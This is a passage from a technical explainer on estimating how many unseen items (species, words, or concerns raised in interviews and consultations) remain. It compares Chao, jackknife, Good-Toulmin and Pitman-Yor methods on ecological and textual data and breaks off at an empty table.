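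The interval describes how much Chao2 would vary if Griffin and Hauser had interviewed a different thirty customers from the same population. Those customers might have produced 33 or 44 singletons instead of 38. The interval assumes that the interviews were independent and that the coders would have applied the same rule in the same way. It doesn't account for customers the recruiters couldn't have reached.

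The interval describes uncertainty about a lower bound on the total number of concerns. If the missing concerns are rarer than those mentioned only once, more interviews narrow the interval around an estimate that is still too low, although the estimate rises as rarer concerns begin to appear twice. The interval can miss the true total by a wide margin when there are very many rare concerns.

Suppose that a consultation gathers 10,000 mentions. Besides common concerns that all appear many times, there are 200 concerns that each have a one-in-10,000 chance per mention and 5,000 that each have a one-in-ten-million chance. The consultation should find about 79 singletons and 37 doubletons, nearly all from the 200. Chao1 then gives about 84 missing concerns, with a 95% interval from 47 to 149, although about 5,070 are actually missing.

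The upper end of such an interval therefore means little unless the project can defend an assumption about its rarest concerns. The lower end is more trustworthy, but it can be too high. Mao and Lindsay compared their lower limit for the genes with one from *resampling*, which simulates many new samples from a fitted model and measures how much the estimate varies across them. For Chao1, resampling gave a lower limit of about 5,400 genes, compared with about 4,400 from their method. Resampling assumes the fitted mixture of probabilities is correct, whereas their method allows for every mixture that could plausibly have produced the data.

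## Forecasting what further collection would find

A project that has interviewed thirty people and has money for ten more interviews will want to know how many new concerns to expect from them. This is easier to estimate than the total number of concerns, because the rarest concerns are unlikely to come up in the next ten interviews either. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) explains that a forecast therefore needs no assumption about the rarest items, whereas an estimate of the total does.

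Forecasting gets harder the further ahead it reaches. The *extrapolation factor*, t, is the size of the planned further sample divided by that of the current sample, so ten more interviews after thirty give t = 1/3. Up to t = 1, a simple formula works for any population. By t = 10, the forecast depends mostly on the project's assumptions about rare concerns.

### Corbet's return trip

Corbet's butterfly counts appear in Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*. He caught 620 species in two years, 118 of them once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times.

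I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula in 1956 for the number of new species that a return trip would find:

new species ≈ t f1 − t² f2 + t³ f3 − t⁴ f4 + …

For a second trip as long as the first, t is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − …. It comes to 75 after either fifteen or twenty-four terms, and to 82 after thirty, using the longer table that Ma and Yang print. Twenty-four is the best place to stop because Corbet no longer collected every specimen he saw of a species once he had 24, so the higher counts don't show how common those species were.

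*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* derives the formula for a second sample of equal size, and the general case works in the same way. Suppose that a trip like the first catches a given species λ times on average, and that the catches follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. The chance that the first trip misses the species and a second trip, t times as long, finds it is:

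e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ))

The part in brackets equals tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …. Multiplying each term by e^(−λ) gives t times the chance of catching the species exactly once on the first trip, minus t² times the chance of catching it exactly twice, and so on. Adding these chances up over all species gives the expected values of f1, f2 and the rest. The result holds for any mixture of λs. For a single further mention, t is 1/n, and the first term is the Good-Turing estimate, f1/n.

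Because the signs alternate, at t = 1 a butterfly species that Corbet caught ten times lowers the forecast by one, and a species he caught eleven times raises it by one. Whether he caught ten or eleven was luck, so these terms roughly cancel on average but add noise. Eriksson proves that for t up to 1 this noise is approximately normal in large samples, and shows how to estimate it. At t = 1, the standard error is √(501 + 75) = 24, where 501 is the number of species in the sum and 75 is the forecast. A 95% prediction interval for Corbet's second trip therefore runs from about 28 to 122 new species. The interval is wide, but Eriksson also proves that at t = 1 no method can reduce the worst-case squared error by more than half.

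Shorter forecasts have much less of this noise. At t = 1/3, a concern that ten people raised changes the forecast by only 1/59,049. For ten more interviews about coolers and picnic baskets, the first three terms, 38/3 − 43/9 + 29/27, give a forecast of about nine new needs.

### Why the formula fails beyond t = 1

If Corbet had gone back for four years instead of two, t would be 2 and each successive count would get twice the weight of the one before. The three species he caught 24 times would alone subtract 50 million from the estimate. The sum of all 24 terms is about minus 29 million new species. *BUTTERFLY*, a study of RNA sequencing, likewise got very good results up to t = 1 and wild ones beyond when it used the formula to predict how many new molecules further sequencing would reveal.

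Stopping the sum early doesn't help much by itself. For Corbet's four-year trip, the estimate is 236 after one term, −60 after two, 292 after three, −92 after four and 836 after five. But the errors tend to alternate between too high and too low, so averaging over several stopping points cancels much of the error.

Orlitsky and colleagues choose the stopping point at random and average the resulting estimates. For t = 2 and a sample the size of Corbet's, their rule is equivalent to tossing five fair coins and stopping after as many terms as there are heads. The probability of five heads is 1/32, so the extreme value of 836 gets little weight. The weighted average of the estimates at all six possible stopping points, from zero to five terms, is 121 new species. For other values of t, the probability of heads is 2/(2 + t), and the number of tosses is half the base-3 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1),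 rounded up. The calculation needs no actual coin tosses, because the average equals the original sum with each term multiplied by the probability of reaching it.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted had already used weights of this kind in 1976 to study Shakespeare's vocabulary, but they had no guarantee of accuracy and no clear rule for choosing the number of tosses. For Corbet's four years, going from four tosses to six would raise the forecast from 104 new species to 147. Chance variation in the counts matters even more, giving a 95% range of roughly 27 to 215.

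#### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Orlitsky and colleagues prove that their method works for any population as long as t is small compared with the logarithm of n, and that no method can do fundamentally better. If a method could forecast much further ahead, adding its forecast to the number of concerns already found would estimate the total more accurately than Wu and Yang's limits allow.

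The largest usable t grows very slowly with n because it depends on the logarithm of n. If a project wants the typical error to be at most 10% of the number of further mentions, whatever the population, t can be about 0.4 times the natural logarithm of n, ignoring constants that matter in small samples. That is 2.7 for 1,000 mentions and 5.5 for a million. This standard is still loose, since at t = 2.7 a forecast for 2,700 further mentions could have a typical error of 270 concerns.

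Real populations are usually easier to forecast than the worst case. Orlitsky and colleagues tested their method on 1,221 DNA clones from bacteria on six people's forearms, which belonged to 182 species-level groups. A random fifth of the clones was enough for a reasonably accurate forecast of the number of groups in the whole set. They got similar results for the words of *Hamlet* and for a sample of a million American surnames.

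Eriksson applied a more demanding test, checking whether 95% prediction intervals contain the true number 95% of the time. With 1,000 draws from American surnames, the smoothed formula's intervals contained the true number 48% of the time at t = 2 and never at t = 5. These intervals allow for noise in the counts but ignore bias, which smoothing reduces but does not remove. Eriksson's own method uses a computer search to find the weights for f1, f2 and so on that minimise a bound on the worst-case squared error. Its intervals also ignore bias, but they contained the true number about 95% of the time at both values of t. For 5,000 equally common items, they contained it 95% of the time at t = 2 and 78% at t = 5.

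A project might want to forecast only concerns that several people will raise in the next round, since a company is unlikely to act on a single complaint. Hao and Li (2020), in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, prove that the limit on how far ahead one can forecast items that appear at least μ times is about (log n)/μ. A forecast of concerns raised at least five times can therefore reach only about a fifth as far ahead as a forecast of concerns raised at least once.

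### Curves that flatten at an estimated total

Ecologists often forecast by a different route. They first estimate how many species are missing, then work out how quickly further sampling would find them. Colwell, Chao and colleagues (2012), in *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison*, give the formula for m more people:

new concerns ≈ Q0 × [1 − (1 − Q1/(Q1 + nQ0))^m]

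Q0 is the estimated number of missing concerns, usually from Chao2. The formula gives every missing concern the same chance of coming up in an interview, Q1/(Q1 + nQ0). For the coolers, Q0 is 16.2 and the chance is 7.2%, so ten more interviews should find 8.6 of the missing needs.

Griffin and Hauser's Beta model and the first-order jackknife also imply forecasts.

| Method | New needs in ten more interviews | New needs in thirty more | All missing needs |
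|---|---|---|---|
| Chao2 curve | 8.6 | 14.5 | 16 |
| Beta model | 7.2 | 14.3 | 25 |
| First-order jackknife | 9.2 | 18.4 | 37 |

The estimates of how many needs are missing differ by more than a factor of two, but the forecasts for ten more interviews differ by at most two needs. Someone deciding whether to pay for those interviews therefore doesn't have to settle which total is right. At current rates, each interview would add a little less than one new need.

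The same formula estimates that reaching 99% of Chao2's 236 needs would take about 26 more interviews. This figure is less certain than the forecast because it depends on the estimated total number of needs. If the Beta model were right and there were 245 needs, those 26 interviews would bring the list to only about 95% of them.

The curve's flattening at the estimated total also limits how far it can be extended. Colwell and colleagues report reasonable results up to about double or triple the original sample, or t of 1 to 2. In one example, 237 beetles from an old-growth forest in Costa Rica belonged to 112 species. They forecast 64 more species from another 200 beetles, with a standard error of 15 for the resulting total, and 224 more from another 1,000, with a standard error of 49. Those standard errors don't account for the Chao estimate possibly being too low, which would make the curve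 level off too soon.

The curve can also be calculated for samples smaller than the one collected, which ecologists call *rarefaction*. If k of n people raised a concern, the chance that none of m people chosen at random from the n raised it is C(n − k, m)/C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m people out of n. Adding up these chances over all the observed concerns gives the average number that a group of m would miss. Griffin and Hauser could have used this formula instead of averaging 70,000 random orderings.

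Rarefaction makes samples of different sizes comparable. The old-growth forest yielded 112 species from 237 beetles, while second-growth vegetation nearby yielded 140 species from 976 beetles. A random subset of 237 beetles from the second-growth sample would contain only 70 species. A project that interviewed 1,000 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers should make the same adjustment before claiming that the English speakers have more varied concerns.

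### The Pitman-Yor process

The *Pitman-Yor process* forecasts further ahead by assuming a particular pattern among the rare concerns. It is a Bayesian model, which means that it starts from a probability distribution over possible populations and updates it with the data. The predictions follow a simple rule. After n mentions of k distinct concerns, the next mention is of a new concern with probability:

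(θ + σk)/(θ + n)

A concern with c mentions so far comes up next with probability (c − σ)/(θ + n). The parameter σ, which lies between 0 and 1, is called the *discount* because the rule subtracts it from each known concern's count and adds the amount subtracted to the weight for new concerns. The other parameter, θ, has the most effect when n is small.

Once n and k are large, the chance of a new concern is close to σk/n. Increasing the number of mentions by 1% then makes the list about σ% longer, so the list grows roughly in proportion to n to the power σ. With σ = 0.5, each tenfold increase in mentions makes the list about three times as long. With σ = 0, growth is much slower, and each doubling of mentions adds about θ × ln 2 concerns. The *logarithmic series*, Fisher's original answer to Corbet, grows the same way.

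A researcher can fit the model by finding the σ and θ that maximize the product of the probabilities the rule gives to each mention in turn. The order of the mentions doesn't affect the product. *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen* (Contardi, Dolera and Favaro, 2025) also estimates the parameters from the data, using an *empirical Bayes* procedure. For populations with a power-law tail, Eriksson recommends the shortcut of estimating σ as the share of listed concerns that are singletons, then forecasting k × ((1 + t)^σ − 1) new concerns.

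For the full model, the expected number of new concerns in m further mentions is very nearly:

(k + θ/σ) × [((θ + n + m)/(θ + n))^σ − 1]

The exact formula replaces the power with a ratio of two long products, but the difference is negligible in samples of this size. Suppose a project has 1,000 mentions of 200 concerns, with fitted values σ = 0.5 and θ = 10. The next mention is new with probability (10 + 100)/(10 + 1,000), or 0.109. The next 1,000 mentions should bring 220 × (√(2,010/1,010) − 1), or about 90 new concerns. Collecting 9,000 further mentions instead of 1,000 should bring about 473.

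#### A forecast that passes the estimated total

With σ = 0.5, the model implies that about half of the 200 concerns were mentioned only once (f1 ≈ 100) and about an eighth twice (f2 ≈ 25). Chao1 then estimates the total as 200 + 100²/(2 × 25), or 400. But the Pitman-Yor forecast passes 400 after about 2,700 further mentions and reaches 673 after 9,000.

The two results don't contradict each other, because Chao1 estimates a lower bound. But the sample is not evidence that the list will go past 400. When σ is zero or more, the chance of a new concern never reaches zero in the Pitman-Yor model, so the total number of concerns is infinite. The researcher assumes this before collecting any answers. The total is finite when σ is negative, but Contardi and colleagues, like most users of the model, consider only values of zero or more.

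Collecting a little more data would not show whether the Chao1 curve or the Pitman-Yor model is right. From the same counts, Chao1 forecasts about 79 new concerns in the next 1,000 mentions and Pitman-Yor forecasts 90, a difference that chance could easily produce. For the next 9,000 mentions, the forecasts are 198 and 473. Collecting that many would show which is right, but by then the project would have paid for the whole collection.

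The observed counts can sometimes rule the model out. If σ is zero or more, doubletons should be at most about half as numerous as singletons. Shakespeare's words are well within this limit. The cooler interviews, with 43 doubletons and 38 singletons, far exceed it, so a model that assumes an endless list fits those needs poorly. Corbet's 74 doubletons and 118 singletons are only slightly over the limit, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant departure from the logarithmic series.

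This table uses Corbet's butterfly data to show how much the choice of method affects forecasts at different distances. The power-law row uses Eriksson's shortcut with σ = 118/620, and the logarithmic-series row uses Fisher's fitted constant of 135.

| Forecast of new species | Two more years (t = 1) | Four more (t = 2) | Eighteen more (t = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-Toulmin, smoothed beyond t = 1 | 75 | 121 | out of range |
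| Chao1 curve | 67 | 86 | 94 |
| Logarithmic series | 93 | 148 | 310 |
| Power law | 87 | 144 | 341 |

All four forecasts for two years fall well within the interval of 28 to 122. The highest forecast for eighteen years is more than three times the lowest. Ma and Yang's table includes 304 species that Corbet did not catch. If those were all the species he had missed, the power law's forecast of 341 would have been too high, and the logarithmic series' 310 slightly so. If he could have caught most of the 304, the Chao1 curve would eventually have been far too low. He may not have been able to catch some of them, since he noted that collections from such regions usually contain few of the butterflies that fly at dusk.

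### What the credible intervals leave out

A Bayesian forecast comes with a *credible interval*, which contains the number of new concerns with a stated probability if the model is right. Contardi and colleagues show that when the samples are large, the forecast distribution is close to a normal curve, and they give formulas for its mean and variance, which make the interval quick to calculate. An earlier approximation required simulation, tended to give intervals that were too narrow, and did not work when σ was zero.

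In the example with 1,000 mentions, their formulas give 95% intervals of about 69 to 111 new concerns for the next 1,000 mentions and 400 to 545 for the next 9,000. These intervals assume that σ and θ are known. With θ still 10, the forecast for the next 9,000 mentions would fall well outside its interval if σ were 0.4 instead of 0.5 (338 new concerns) or if it were 0.6 (641).

An error of 0.1 in σ is quite possible with a sample of this size. Eriksson proves that, under a power law, the error in his estimate of σ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−σ/2), where n is the number of mentions. If it shrinks only at that rate, halving the error when σ = 0.5 would take sixteen times as many mentions. A project should therefore repeat the forecast for a range of plausible values of σ, or use a fully Bayesian analysis that gives σ its own distribution.

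Contardi and colleagues judged their approximate intervals by how closely they matched exact ones, which come from simulating the Pitman-Yor rule many times. This is a good test of the approximation, but it doesn't test whether the rule suits the population.

The Pitman-Yor model can fit a population very badly. If there are only 500 concerns, all equally common, a sample of 1,000 mentions should contain about 432 of them and miss 68. The model's best fit has σ = 0, the lowest value allowed, and θ of about 289. It forecasts 166 new concerns in the next 1,000 mentions, with a 95% interval of about 143 to 189, but only 68 are left to find and about 58 would turn up. The Good-Toulmin formula would forecast 58 on average, with a typical error of about 22.

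Concerns are unlikely to be equally common, but their frequencies could follow a power law only over the range a project has observed. For example, a narrow question about a single product might have only a few hundred possible answers at the chosen level of detail. A power law fitted to the first 1,000 mentions would keep predicting new concerns after all of them had been found. Early counts can also suggest that the list is nearly complete when a long tail of unusual personal circumstances lies beyond a core of common complaints.

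Eriksson compared the main methods on the text of *Hamlet*, butterfly records, social network messages, DNA fragments and packs of trading cards. Neither the power-law methods nor those that weight the counts directly were consistently better. The power-law methods weren't consistently better even for long-range forecasts, where in theory they should have the greatest advantage.

### When each person raises several concerns

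All the Pitman-Yor calculations above treat mentions as independent draws, but answers from the same interview are not independent. *Scaled Process Priors for Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of the Unseen Genetic Variation* addresses the corresponding problem in genetics, where each person carries many variants. The usual Bayesian model for such data is the *Indian buffet process*, named after a story about a restaurant with an endless buffet. Each customer takes some of the dishes that earlier customers chose, favouring the popular ones, and then tries a random number of new dishes.

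In the simplest version, if each person raises five concerns on average, the hundredth person adds an average of 5/100, or 0.05, new concerns. More flexible versions include a discount parameter like σ, which makes the number of new concerns per person fall more slowly.

In these models, interviewees' answers affect the forecast only through the fitted parameters. Once those are fixed, the forecast depends on how many people the project has interviewed, but not on what they said. In the simplest version, the hundredth person adds 0.05 new concerns on average, whether the first 99 people produced 20 concerns or 60. *Scaled processes* modify the models so that the forecast also depends on the number of distinct concerns found so far. A project that has already found unusually many concerns should then expect more new concerns than one that has found few.

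The buffet models that put no limit on the number of possible concerns also imply that doubletons are at most about half as numerous as singletons, so these models would be a poor choice for the cooler data. The Beta model or the Chao2 curve is more suitable for long interviews about one product. The buffet models suit a broad subject on which most people raise a few concerns and many concerns come up only once.

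The Good-Toulmin formula still works on average when we replace f1, f2, ... with the incidence counts Q1, Q2, .... Its error is harder to judge. Eriksson proves that if nobody raises more than B concerns, the worst-case error for t up to 1 is at most B times as large as the corresponding bound for single mentions. This result holds for any pattern of clustering, even if everyone who raises one concern also raises the same twenty others. It is too weak to be useful for interviews in which each person raises dozens of concerns.

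Nobody has yet found a satisfactory prediction interval for data with strong clustering. As a rough check, Eriksson suggests counting the pairs of concerns that first appeared in the same person's answers, and treating the clustering as negligible if there are few such pairs compared with the number of concerns. The cooler interviews would fail this check, because a first customer who voiced 39 needs would produce 741 pairs, more than three times the number of needs on the final list. Short written answers with one or two concerns each are much more likely to pass.

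### When the order of the answers matters

All of these forecasts assume that the next people will resemble the people already interviewed. In Eriksson's comparison, the social network messages broke this assumption. The task was to use an initial part of the messages to forecast how many different users would appear in the full set. Methods that worked well when he shuffled the messages did not when he kept them in their true order, probably because users kept joining or changing their habits.

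A consultation on AI could have the same problem if activists respond in the first week and the general public in the last. Shuffling the answers would hide this, as would any calculation based only on f1, f2 and the other counts, because these don't record when an answer arrived. Eriksson suggests keeping the data in its original order and using the early part to forecast the later part. With 1,000 dated answers, a project could forecast the last 500 from the first 500 before relying on a forecast for the next 1,000.

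## How the estimates have fared in ecology

Ecologists can sometimes check an estimate of the total number of species against a known count. On Barro Colorado Island in Panama, researchers have identified all 221,758 trees in a 50-hectare rectangle of tropical forest and found 302 species. A computer can pick a few small plots at random from that record, apply an estimator to the species in them, and compare the result with 302. Repeating this thousands of times shows how far off the estimator usually is.

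### Ten, twenty and fifty plots of forest

Di Biase, Fattorini and Marcelli (2025), in *A design-based view of species richness estimation in environmental surveys*, ran this test 10,000 times for each of three sample sizes, using 10, 20 and 50 circular plots with a radius of 10 metres. Ten plots cover 0.6% of the rectangle and contain about 1,400 trees, and fifty cover 3.1% and contain about 7,000. The table shows the average errors converted into numbers of species. Its last estimator, Lee and Chao's, adapts Chao and Lee's coverage formula to incidence counts.

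| | 10 plots | 20 plots | 50 plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species found | 139 | 172 | 208 |
| Chao2 | 184 | 211 | 239 |
| First-order jackknife | 184 | 214 | 245 |
| Second-order jackknife | 205 | 233 | 260 |
| Lee and Chao | 217 | 248 | 275 |
| True number | 302 | 302 | 302 |

All the estimates are closer to the truth than the raw count, but all are too low. They also rise as the sample grows. Chao2 estimates a total of 184 species from ten plots, but continuing the survey to fifty plots finds 208.

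With fifty plots, 94 species are still missing from the list. Chao2 accounts for only about 31 of them, so its estimate is 21% short of the true total. The second-order jackknife accounts for 52.

The confidence intervals did even worse. Chao2's 95% interval contained the true number of species in 2% of the ten-plot surveys and 16% of the fifty-plot surveys.

Di Biase and colleagues attribute these results to the many species that have only a tiny chance of appearing in any one plot. Bad sampling can't explain the results, since the computer placed every plot at random and independently of the others. Even in a stand of Harvard Forest in Massachusetts with only 55 tree species, Chao2 was 29% too low with ten plots and 17% too low with fifty.

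The fifty-plot survey resembles the thirty interviews about coolers and picnic baskets in some ways. The published errors imply that about 37 of its 208 species appeared in only one plot and a little over 20 in exactly two. The interviews produced 220 needs, of which 38 came up in only one interview and 43 in exactly two. The larger number of needs that came up twice is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the needs voiced once are less rare than the species found once. But Chao2 and the jackknives, which estimate that the interviews missed between 16 and 37 needs, greatly underestimated the number of missing species in this forest. If customers' needs have a similar tail of very rare items, the estimates for the interviews are too low as well.

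Lee and Chao's formula did best because it allows for unequal probabilities, but it was still 28% short with ten plots. With the true coefficient of variation and the expected counts, it would have been only 11% short, so most of the error came from estimating those quantities from the sample. The later version, ICE, which the popular program SPADE uses, was 38% short with the same ten plots. Di Biase and colleagues criticise ICE for splitting species into frequent and infrequent ones, and for starting from a poor initial estimate of the total.

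### Tests with better results

Colwell and Coddington had much more success when they tested the estimators on B. Butler and R. L. Chazdon's survey of buried seeds. Seedlings of 34 species germinated from the survey's 121 soil samples, which were taken across one hectare of forest in Costa Rica. Colwell and Coddington recalculated the estimates from random subsets of the samples.

| | 12 samples | 25 samples | 121 samples |
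|---|---|---|---|
| Species found | 18.6 | 25.2 | 34.0 |
| Chao1 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Chao2 | 34.6 | 35.5 | 36.3 |
| First-order jackknife | 26.5 | 33.6 | 37.0 |
| Second-order jackknife | 30.8 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Chao and Lee, second version | 44.4 | 50.2 | 39.2 |

From twelve samples containing fewer than 100 seedlings, Chao2 predicted the number of species found in all 121 samples to within one species. This was an easier test than the one on Barro Colorado Island because the estimates were compared with the number of species found in the full survey, which left out any species too rare to appear in the 121 samples.

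The estimates have also been good for simulated communities. Chiu (2023), in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, simulated a community of 1,000 species. Samples of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 individuals contained an average of 389, 574, 772 and 923 species, and Chao1 gave average totals of 786, 900, 971 and 994. The smallest samples contained less than 40% of the species, yet Chao1 reached 79% of the true number. On Barro Colorado Island, ten plots contained 46% of the species, but Chao2 reached only 61%.

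The difference probably comes from the rarest species. Chao1 works well when the missing species are about as common as the singletons, and whoever designs a simulation decides whether they are. Di Biase and colleagues point out that most published simulations draw their data from artificial sets of probabilities, and that the estimators look much worse on real communities. The forest example is therefore the more useful warning for a project collecting concerns, since the project can't control how rare the rarest concerns are.

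Chiu also proposes a correction that uses the number of species seen three times. It increases Chao1's estimate of the missing species by up to half, with the largest increase when detection rates are very uneven. Adding half to the number of missing species in Chao2's ten-plot estimate for Barro Colorado Island would raise the total from 184 to about 207, still nearly a third too low.

### No estimator is best everywhere

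Chao and Lee's approach gave the worst estimates for the seeds and the best for the forest. Reese, Wilson and Flather (2014), in *Performance of species richness estimators across assemblage types and survey parameters*, looked for a pattern in such results by comparing 13 estimators with the raw count in simulated communities. The communities differed in their number of species, how evenly individuals were divided among species, how individuals were arranged in space, and how easy they were to detect. The study also varied the amount of sampling and the survey design.

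Most of the estimators were less biased than the raw count. The most accurate were a little-used group based on how similar the results are when the surveys are repeatedly divided into subsets, rather than the Chao estimators or the jackknives. Reese and colleagues note that no single estimator has consistently performed best. In *When to use species richness estimators to infer about diversity losses*, Arellano (2024) takes the most extreme biases from their results and widens them by two standard deviations, which gives a range from 62% too low to 21% too high.

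In the simulations by Reese and colleagues, the estimators' performance ultimately depended on the share of species in the sample. *Estimating species richness*, which tested nine estimators on simulated landscapes, reached the same conclusion. It also found that the estimators were less biased and more precise than two methods that extrapolate the accumulation curve, and that the raw count was the most biased.

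A project can't use the share it has found to choose an estimator, because calculating that share requires an estimate of the total. It can compare several estimates, but agreement among them isn't strong evidence that they are right. With ten plots on Barro Colorado Island, Chao2, ICE and the first-order jackknife all gave totals between 184 and 187.

### Adding species that experts already know

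Botanists often search for rare plants on cliffs, along streams and in other unusual habitats. A list made this way isn't a random sample, so it can't supply the counts that the estimators need, but it can show that an estimate is too low.

Di Biase and colleagues compared random plots with botanists' lists in four protected areas of Tuscany. In Maremma Regional Park, 90 plots contained 608 plant species and the botanists had listed 846. The plots and the list together contained 962 species, more than any estimate the SPADE software produced from the plots alone. Every estimate was also below the known number in Foreste Casentinesi National Park. In the Poggio all'Olmo reserve, only the second-order jackknife exceeded the known number. The estimates were plausible in the fourth area, Duna Feniglia, but there the botanists' list added only four species to the 202 in the plots.

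The proposed remedy is to count the species on the botanists' list, estimate the number of other species from the plots with Lee and Chao's formula, and add the two numbers. In the Barro Colorado test, this reduced the average error to between 2% too low and 5% too high, but the test assumed that the botanists had already found all 91 of the rarest species. For Maremma, where nobody knows the true total, the combined estimate is 1,390 species, with an interval from 966 to 1,814.

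A project on AI could use the same method. People who run complaint lines, patient groups or disability organisations may know of concerns that a random sample of thirty or a thousand people would miss. The project could list these concerns after checking that somebody holds them, then use the random sample to estimate how many others there are. It would have to apply the same matching rule to both sources, because a concern described in two ways would be counted twice.

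### How many trees are undiscovered?

Ecologists also use these methods where no census is possible. *The number of tree species on Earth* (2022) estimates that Earth has about 73,000 tree species, of which about 9,000 are undiscovered. Of the undiscovered species, roughly 40% are in South America and nearly a third may be rare, with very small populations in limited areas.

An estimate like this is much less precise about the undiscovered species than about the total. Subtracting the 9,000 undiscovered species from the total of 73,000 leaves about 64,000 known ones. If the total is 10% too low, the true number is about 81,000, and about 17,000 species are undiscovered. Di Biase and colleagues cite this work, led by Roberto Cazzolla Gatti, as an example of how widely botanists use Chao2-type estimates, which tend to be too low. Di Biase's results for small plots can't be applied directly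 to the whole planet, but it would be safer to read the 9,000 as a minimum.

### A million microbes or a trillion

Estimates of the number of kinds of microbe differ by a factor of about a million. In 2016, Kenneth Locey and Jay Lennon predicted that the Earth has about a trillion kinds. They started from the total number of microbes and the number belonging to the most common kind, rather than from singletons and doubletons. They assumed that abundances follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the abundances form a bell curve, and calculated how many kinds there would have to be.

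The statistician Amy Willis replied that extrapolating abundance curves in this way has no predictive power for microbial diversity. Locey and Lennon answered by applying their method to birds, whose species are mostly known, and came within 6% of the accepted number. That is a success, but it is only one test, on a group with far fewer species and individuals than microbes.

In *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity*, Louca, Mazel and colleagues (2019) used the counts instead. They combined DNA from 34,368 samples in 492 studies and grouped sequences of one gene that were at least 97% alike, which gave 739,880 kinds of microbe. They treated each study as a sampling unit, as an interview project would treat each person, and applied several estimators to the numbers of kinds found in one study, two studies and so on. The estimated totals ranged from about 0.9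 million to 1.6 million.

They also checked sequences from other databases and surveys against their list, and between 89% and 96% of those in three databases matched a kind on it. Dividing 739,880 by these shares, the same calculation used for marked and recaptured animals, gives between 0.77 and 0.83 million kinds. The overall range, from about 0.8 to 1.6 million, means the list contained between 47% and 96% of all kinds. Its coverage was at least 99.98%, so a new sequence would almost certainly belong to a kind already on the list, even though up to about half of all kinds could be missing.

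Lennon and Locey (2020), in *More support for Earth's massive microbiome*, replied that these samples don't represent the planet. Most came from central North America, central Europe and eastern China. To show why this matters, they simulated 10 million individuals of 100,000 species. Chao2 and ICE quickly approached the true number when the species were similar in abundance and spread evenly, but were far too low when the species were uneven in abundance and clustered in space. *Estimating species richness* had found that spatial patterns generally made little difference, so the effect may depend on how strong the clustering is. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the simulation doesn't show how large the error is in Louca and colleagues' data.

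When Lennon and Locey applied their own method to the 2019 data, they got about 100 trillion kinds, a hundred times their earlier prediction. They treat this as support because it is closer to a trillion than to a million. Another reviewer, Sean Gibbons, defended the approach on biological grounds, arguing that microbes, unlike coloured marbles drawn from a bag, keep dividing and mutating, so more cells should produce more kinds.

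That may justify expecting more kinds where there are more cells, but it doesn't show that a lognormal curve gives the right number. A method whose answer changes a hundredfold between data sets is of little use for planning a survey. Louca and colleagues' estimate is better supported as a count of the kinds of microbe that surveys like theirs can find than as a total for the Earth. The databases they checked it against may have the same geographical gaps, so a high rate of matches doesn't rule out many unknown kinds in unsampled places.

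Their treatment of rare kinds may also have lowered the estimate. To avoid counting sequencing errors as new microbes (the false singletons described earlier), they kept only kinds that appeared in at least two samples of the same study, which they acknowledge may have removed some real ones. The estimate also depends on how a kind is defined. When they required sequences to be 99% alike instead of 97%, it rose to between 3 and 9 million.

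### When ecologists trust the numbers

The estimators are most dependable when the sampling units are random and come from one reasonably uniform place and period. Colwell and colleagues (2012) add that no method detects every species equally well, so a sample can only be random within the capabilities of the method. The equivalent for an elicitation is to ask a random sample of one population the same questions within a short period. Responses to an open web form are more like a museum collection, to which people contributed whatever they happened to find. Di Biase and colleagues quote a warning about such collections that "quantity of data is no substitute for representativeness".

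Ecologists also want the sample to contain a good share of the species. Colwell and Coddington expect the jackknife estimates to keep rising with sample size until the sample includes about half the species, but on Barro Colorado Island they were still rising when the plots contained 69%. A project can check whether its own estimate is still rising by recalculating it from random subsets of its interviews. If the estimate from all thirty people is clearly higher than the average estimate from subsets of fifteen, the project should treat the result as a minimum.

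The missing species must also be no rarer than the estimator assumes. A botanist surveying local plants may have some idea of how rare the missing ones are from floras of similar places, but nobody has a comparable record of rare concerns about AI. There is probably a long tail of such concerns, so a broad consultation is likely to be more like a survey of a tropical forest than a survey of a hectare of buried seeds.

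Tests on real surveys also support trusting short forecasts more than estimates of the total. Colwell, Mao and Chang (2004), in *Interpolating, extrapolating, and comparing incidence-based species accumulation curves*, tested a flexible model on surveys of birds, ants, seeds and trees. They concluded that it performed well when extrapolating to surveys two or three times as large as the original but did not reliably estimate the total number of species.

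## How the estimates have fared with words and texts

Forecasts about words are easier to check than forecasts about trees or microbes. A computer can read part of a text, forecast how many new words the rest contains, and then count them. Nobody could check the best-known study this way, because it used all of Shakespeare's known works.

### How many words did Shakespeare know?

*Estimating the number of unseen species: How many words did Shakespeare know?* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) uses data from a concordance, an index of every word in the plays and poems. The works contain 884,647 words, 31,534 of them different. Each distinct spelling counts separately, so "girl" and "girls" are two words. Shakespeare used 14,376 words once, 4,343 twice, 2,292 three times and 1,463 four times.

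The Good-Toulmin formula (14,376 − 4,343 + 2,292 − …) gives an estimate of 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178, if as much new Shakespeare were found as is already known. Efron and Thisted also fitted a curve that Fisher had used for butterflies, which gives 11,483. They settled on about 11,460, with an expected error of less than 150. This forecast is much more precise than the one for Corbet's return trip because it is based on thousands of rare words instead of a few hundred rare butterflies.

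The curve also fits the counts very well, with every error below 5% for words used between one and ten times. But it implies that Shakespeare's vocabulary would have kept growing forever, so Efron and Thisted call it "a model we know must ultimately fail".

To estimate how many words he knew but never used, they dropped the curve and had a computer search possible vocabularies for the smallest number of unused words that could still have produced roughly the observed counts. The answer was 35,554 if each count could be off by about one standard deviation, and 30,845 if it could be off by two. The first result is the source of the often-quoted figure of at least 35,000 unused words. Chao1, which uses only singletons and doubletons, would give a lower minimum of about 23,800.

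The same search can look for the largest number of new words, and the table shows both limits, allowing one standard deviation.

| Size of the new corpus, relative to the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
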